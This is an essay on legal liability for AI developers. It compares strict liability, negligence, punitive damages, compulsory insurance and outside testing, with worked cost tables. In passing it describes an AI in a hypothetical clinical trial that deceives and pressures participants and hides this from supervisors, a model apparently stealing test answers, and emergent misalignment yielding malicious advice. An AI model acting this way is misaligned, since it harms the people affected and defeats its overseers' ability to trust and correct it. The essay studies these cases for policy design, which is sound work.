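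In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld (2026) observes that developers write safety measures as goals, such as "filter harmful content", so every failure departs from what the developer intended. If every such departure counted as a malfunction that triggered strict liability, developers would face what he calls a "perfection tax" on safety measures. Geistfeld would instead look at what consumers expect, since people who have been adequately warned don't expect a product to be free of all risk.

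Ramakrishnan's version is less severe because the developer can still show that it was careful. Suppose a model fine-tuned in 2024 gave a user malicious advice because of emergent misalignment. The advice would be a good reason to let the case reach a jury, but the developer could respond that experts had not expected the effect. The rule therefore helps victims of discoverable dangers without making developers pay for undiscoverable ones.

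### A $200 billion harm and a $5 billion company

These arguments matter less if the developer can't pay the damages. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than any AI company could cover.

Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion in assets and could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. The developer can choose from three safety programmes. In the following table, the cost to society is the cost of the programme plus the expected harm. The developer's cost is the cost of the programme plus $5 billion multiplied by the chance of losing it.

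| Safety programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to the firm under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Moving from the basic to the advanced programme costs another $40 million. It cuts expected harm by $1 billion but saves the firm only $25 million, so a strictly liable firm stays with the basic programme.

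Negligence can do better because meeting the standard of care frees the firm from liability for the whole $5 billion loss. If the court requires the advanced programme, the firm can adopt it for $50 million and owe no damages. The basic programme would cost it an expected $60 million, including expected liability. The firm therefore chooses the advanced programme, and would do so even with a 39 percent chance of a court wrongly finding it negligent.

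On these figures, negligence would not give the firm an incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, although Ramakrishnan says that it, too, would provide a significant one. The firm's expected loss with no precautions is only $100 million, so liability can't make it worth spending $200 million. If the court insisted on the comprehensive programme, the firm would do better to ignore the standard and return to the basic programme. In this example, a court can get better results by demanding less than the best level of care.

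The advantage of negligence also depends on whether the court can identify the missing precaution. The court can do so when the developer failed to test for a known danger, and it may also be able to require general precautions, such as monitoring. But it can't require the advanced programme if nobody knew it would help.

Limited assets are an even greater problem for precautions that reduce the size of a disaster. Suppose a staged release would cut the harm from $200 billion to $100 billion without changing its probability. A firm with $5 billion in assets would lose all of it either way, so strict liability gives it no reason to stage the release. Yet limiting the size of the harm is one of the few things a developer can do about a danger it can't identify. For catastrophes, the main argument for holding developers strictly liable for undiscoverable risks therefore largely fails unless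 someone else would pay the damages they can't.

The model bill covers a parent company that has day-to-day authority over AI development, and some parent companies have far more than $5 billion. But the bill doesn't cover passive investors, and it doesn't require a developer to have insurance or other funds to pay for a catastrophe.

### Punitive damages and compulsory insurance

Weil has long accepted that ordinary damages can't deter harms that would bankrupt a developer. He therefore proposes awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, an idea he also discusses in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024).

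In Weil's main example, an AI system runs a clinical trial and can't find enough volunteers honestly. It deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 people, causing each a loss of $100,000, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm was $2 billion, so Weil would award each of the 100 people another $20 million.

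The $2 billion award would make the developer bear the full risk only if a smaller accident of this kind was certain to happen and lead to a successful claim. If the chance was one in ten, the developer would pay only $200 million on average, and the award would have to be $20 billion to have the same effect, which Ramakrishnan's $5 billion company couldn't pay. The rarer the smaller accidents, the larger the awards must be, until they too exceed the developer's assets. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, acknowledges that the method fails if such warning accidents are unlikely.

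Weil's proposal also faces legal difficulties. American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and have been reluctant to set them at a high multiple of the victim's loss. In Weil's example the multiple is 200. He thinks state courts could change the malice or recklessness requirement themselves, and that legislatures could do so faster.

A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil replies that regulators must estimate the same risk with less information, because they act before anything has gone wrong. This is fair when a failure is evidence of a system's aims, as in the clinical trial. It is less clear what a jury should conclude from an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, where a model apparently stole test answers and did little damage. Experts' estimates of how likely that incident was to become a catastrophe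 could differ by a factor of a hundred, and the damages would differ by the same factor.

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer that couldn't find affordable insurance, or raise enough money to cover itself, would not be allowed to release the model. The insurer would be a cautious outsider with its own money at stake, and the developer would start paying for the risk as soon as it released the model.

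The cover would not have to equal the possible harm. Suppose an insurer can see which safety programme Ramakrishnan's company uses and charges a premium equal to its own expected loss. The company will choose the advanced programme once its assets and insurance together exceed $8 billion, and the comprehensive programme once they exceed $37.5 billion, which is less than a fifth of the harm. Compulsory insurance could thus achieve what neither strict liability nor negligence could alone.

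But this works only if the premium depends on the safety programme. If the insurer charges the same whichever programme the company chooses, and the company still bears the first $5 billion of any loss, the company returns to the basic programme. An insurer can reward precautions against a known danger when it has test results or past claims. For an undiscoverable danger it may have neither, as the insurers of the swine flu vaccine complained in 1976. Ramakrishnan adds that general-purpose models are especially hard to insure because people can use and modify them in so many ways.

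If insurers refuse cover, the insurance requirement becomes a ban on release. Weil accepts this because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems safe. He rejects American nuclear power as a model for AI liability. Nuclear operators must insure themselves up to a limit, and the public bears most of the remaining risk. In his view, regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but no set of rules would make frontier AI safe. A ban could be justified if a model's dangers exceeded its benefits, but an insurer's refusal doesn't show that they do. The insurer may simply be unable to estimate the risk, and it has no reason to count benefits that go to other people.

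### Which design suits which risk?

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that different uses of AI and different kinds of harm call for different liability rules. The same is true of dangers that differ in how they can be discovered:

| Design | A test would find the danger | Developers suspect the danger, but only use would reveal it | Nobody has thought of the danger |
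|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to investigate | Encourages testing if courts can judge what the test would have shown | Encourages monitoring and staged release if courts require them | Has little effect before the discovery |
| Strict liability without a defence | Encourages testing if the developer can pay | Encourages general precautions and less use if the developer can pay | Has an effect only if the developer expects surprises |
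| Strict liability with a defence for undiscoverable risks | Encourages testing if courts apply the defence narrowly | Has little effect before the discovery | Has little effect before the discovery |
| Compulsory insurance | Works well if premiums depend on test results | Works if insurers can estimate the risk, and may otherwise prevent release | Mostly limits how widely developers release models |
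| Required outside testing | Works even if the developer could not pay for the harm | Helps if the testers continue after release | May find some dangers through broad searches |

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, another model bill, comes close to a duty to investigate. Courts would consider whether a developer had tested its model properly before release, including with independent testers. They would also consider the state of the art, though following it would not be a complete defence. Developers would have to keep their test results and other safety records for six years. If the records were missing, a court could draw adverse conclusions about the matters they should have covered. This would partly remove the advantage of not testing, because the lack of results could count against the developer.

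Ramakrishnan suggests stronger measures of the same kind. A legislature could impose extra damages on a developer that harmed someone and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or had not employed independent investigators. After a catastrophe, the company's officers and directors could be personally liable for not employing such investigators. Their personal wealth would not compensate many victims, but the prospect of losing it might influence them even when further liability could not increase the company's own losses.

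He does not think such measures would be enough. A developer that already faces ruinous claims may even become more reckless. Suppose a company with $5 billion in assets expects to owe $6 billion for an earlier accident. If it stays careful, its shareholders will be left with nothing. If it rushes out a new model that has an even chance of earning $4 billion or causing another disaster, they have an even chance of keeping $3 billion. Further liability can't deter them, because the company already expects to owe more than it has.

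Ramakrishnan therefore wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks before any harm occurs, with government officials or private experts checking that they do. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet emerged, but he now says they are emerging. The Center for AI Policy has proposed a federal law of this kind, under which independent auditors would assess frontier systems and a new agency would review the audits before issuing permits for release.

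Weil doubts that regulators could keep up with the developers they oversee. He thinks regulators are good at enforcing established precautions but poor at encouraging companies to discover new ones. This is a serious objection to a fixed list of required tests, because a company that passed every test on a list written in 2024 could still have produced a model with emergent misalignment.

However, outside testers could search broadly for strange behaviour as well as work from a fixed list. A public agency could pay for the search and share the results, so that no developer had to bear the cost alone. The search would still miss some dangers, but a regulator could limit the harm from those by requiring staged release and monitoring, even from developers with too few assets for liability to deter them much.
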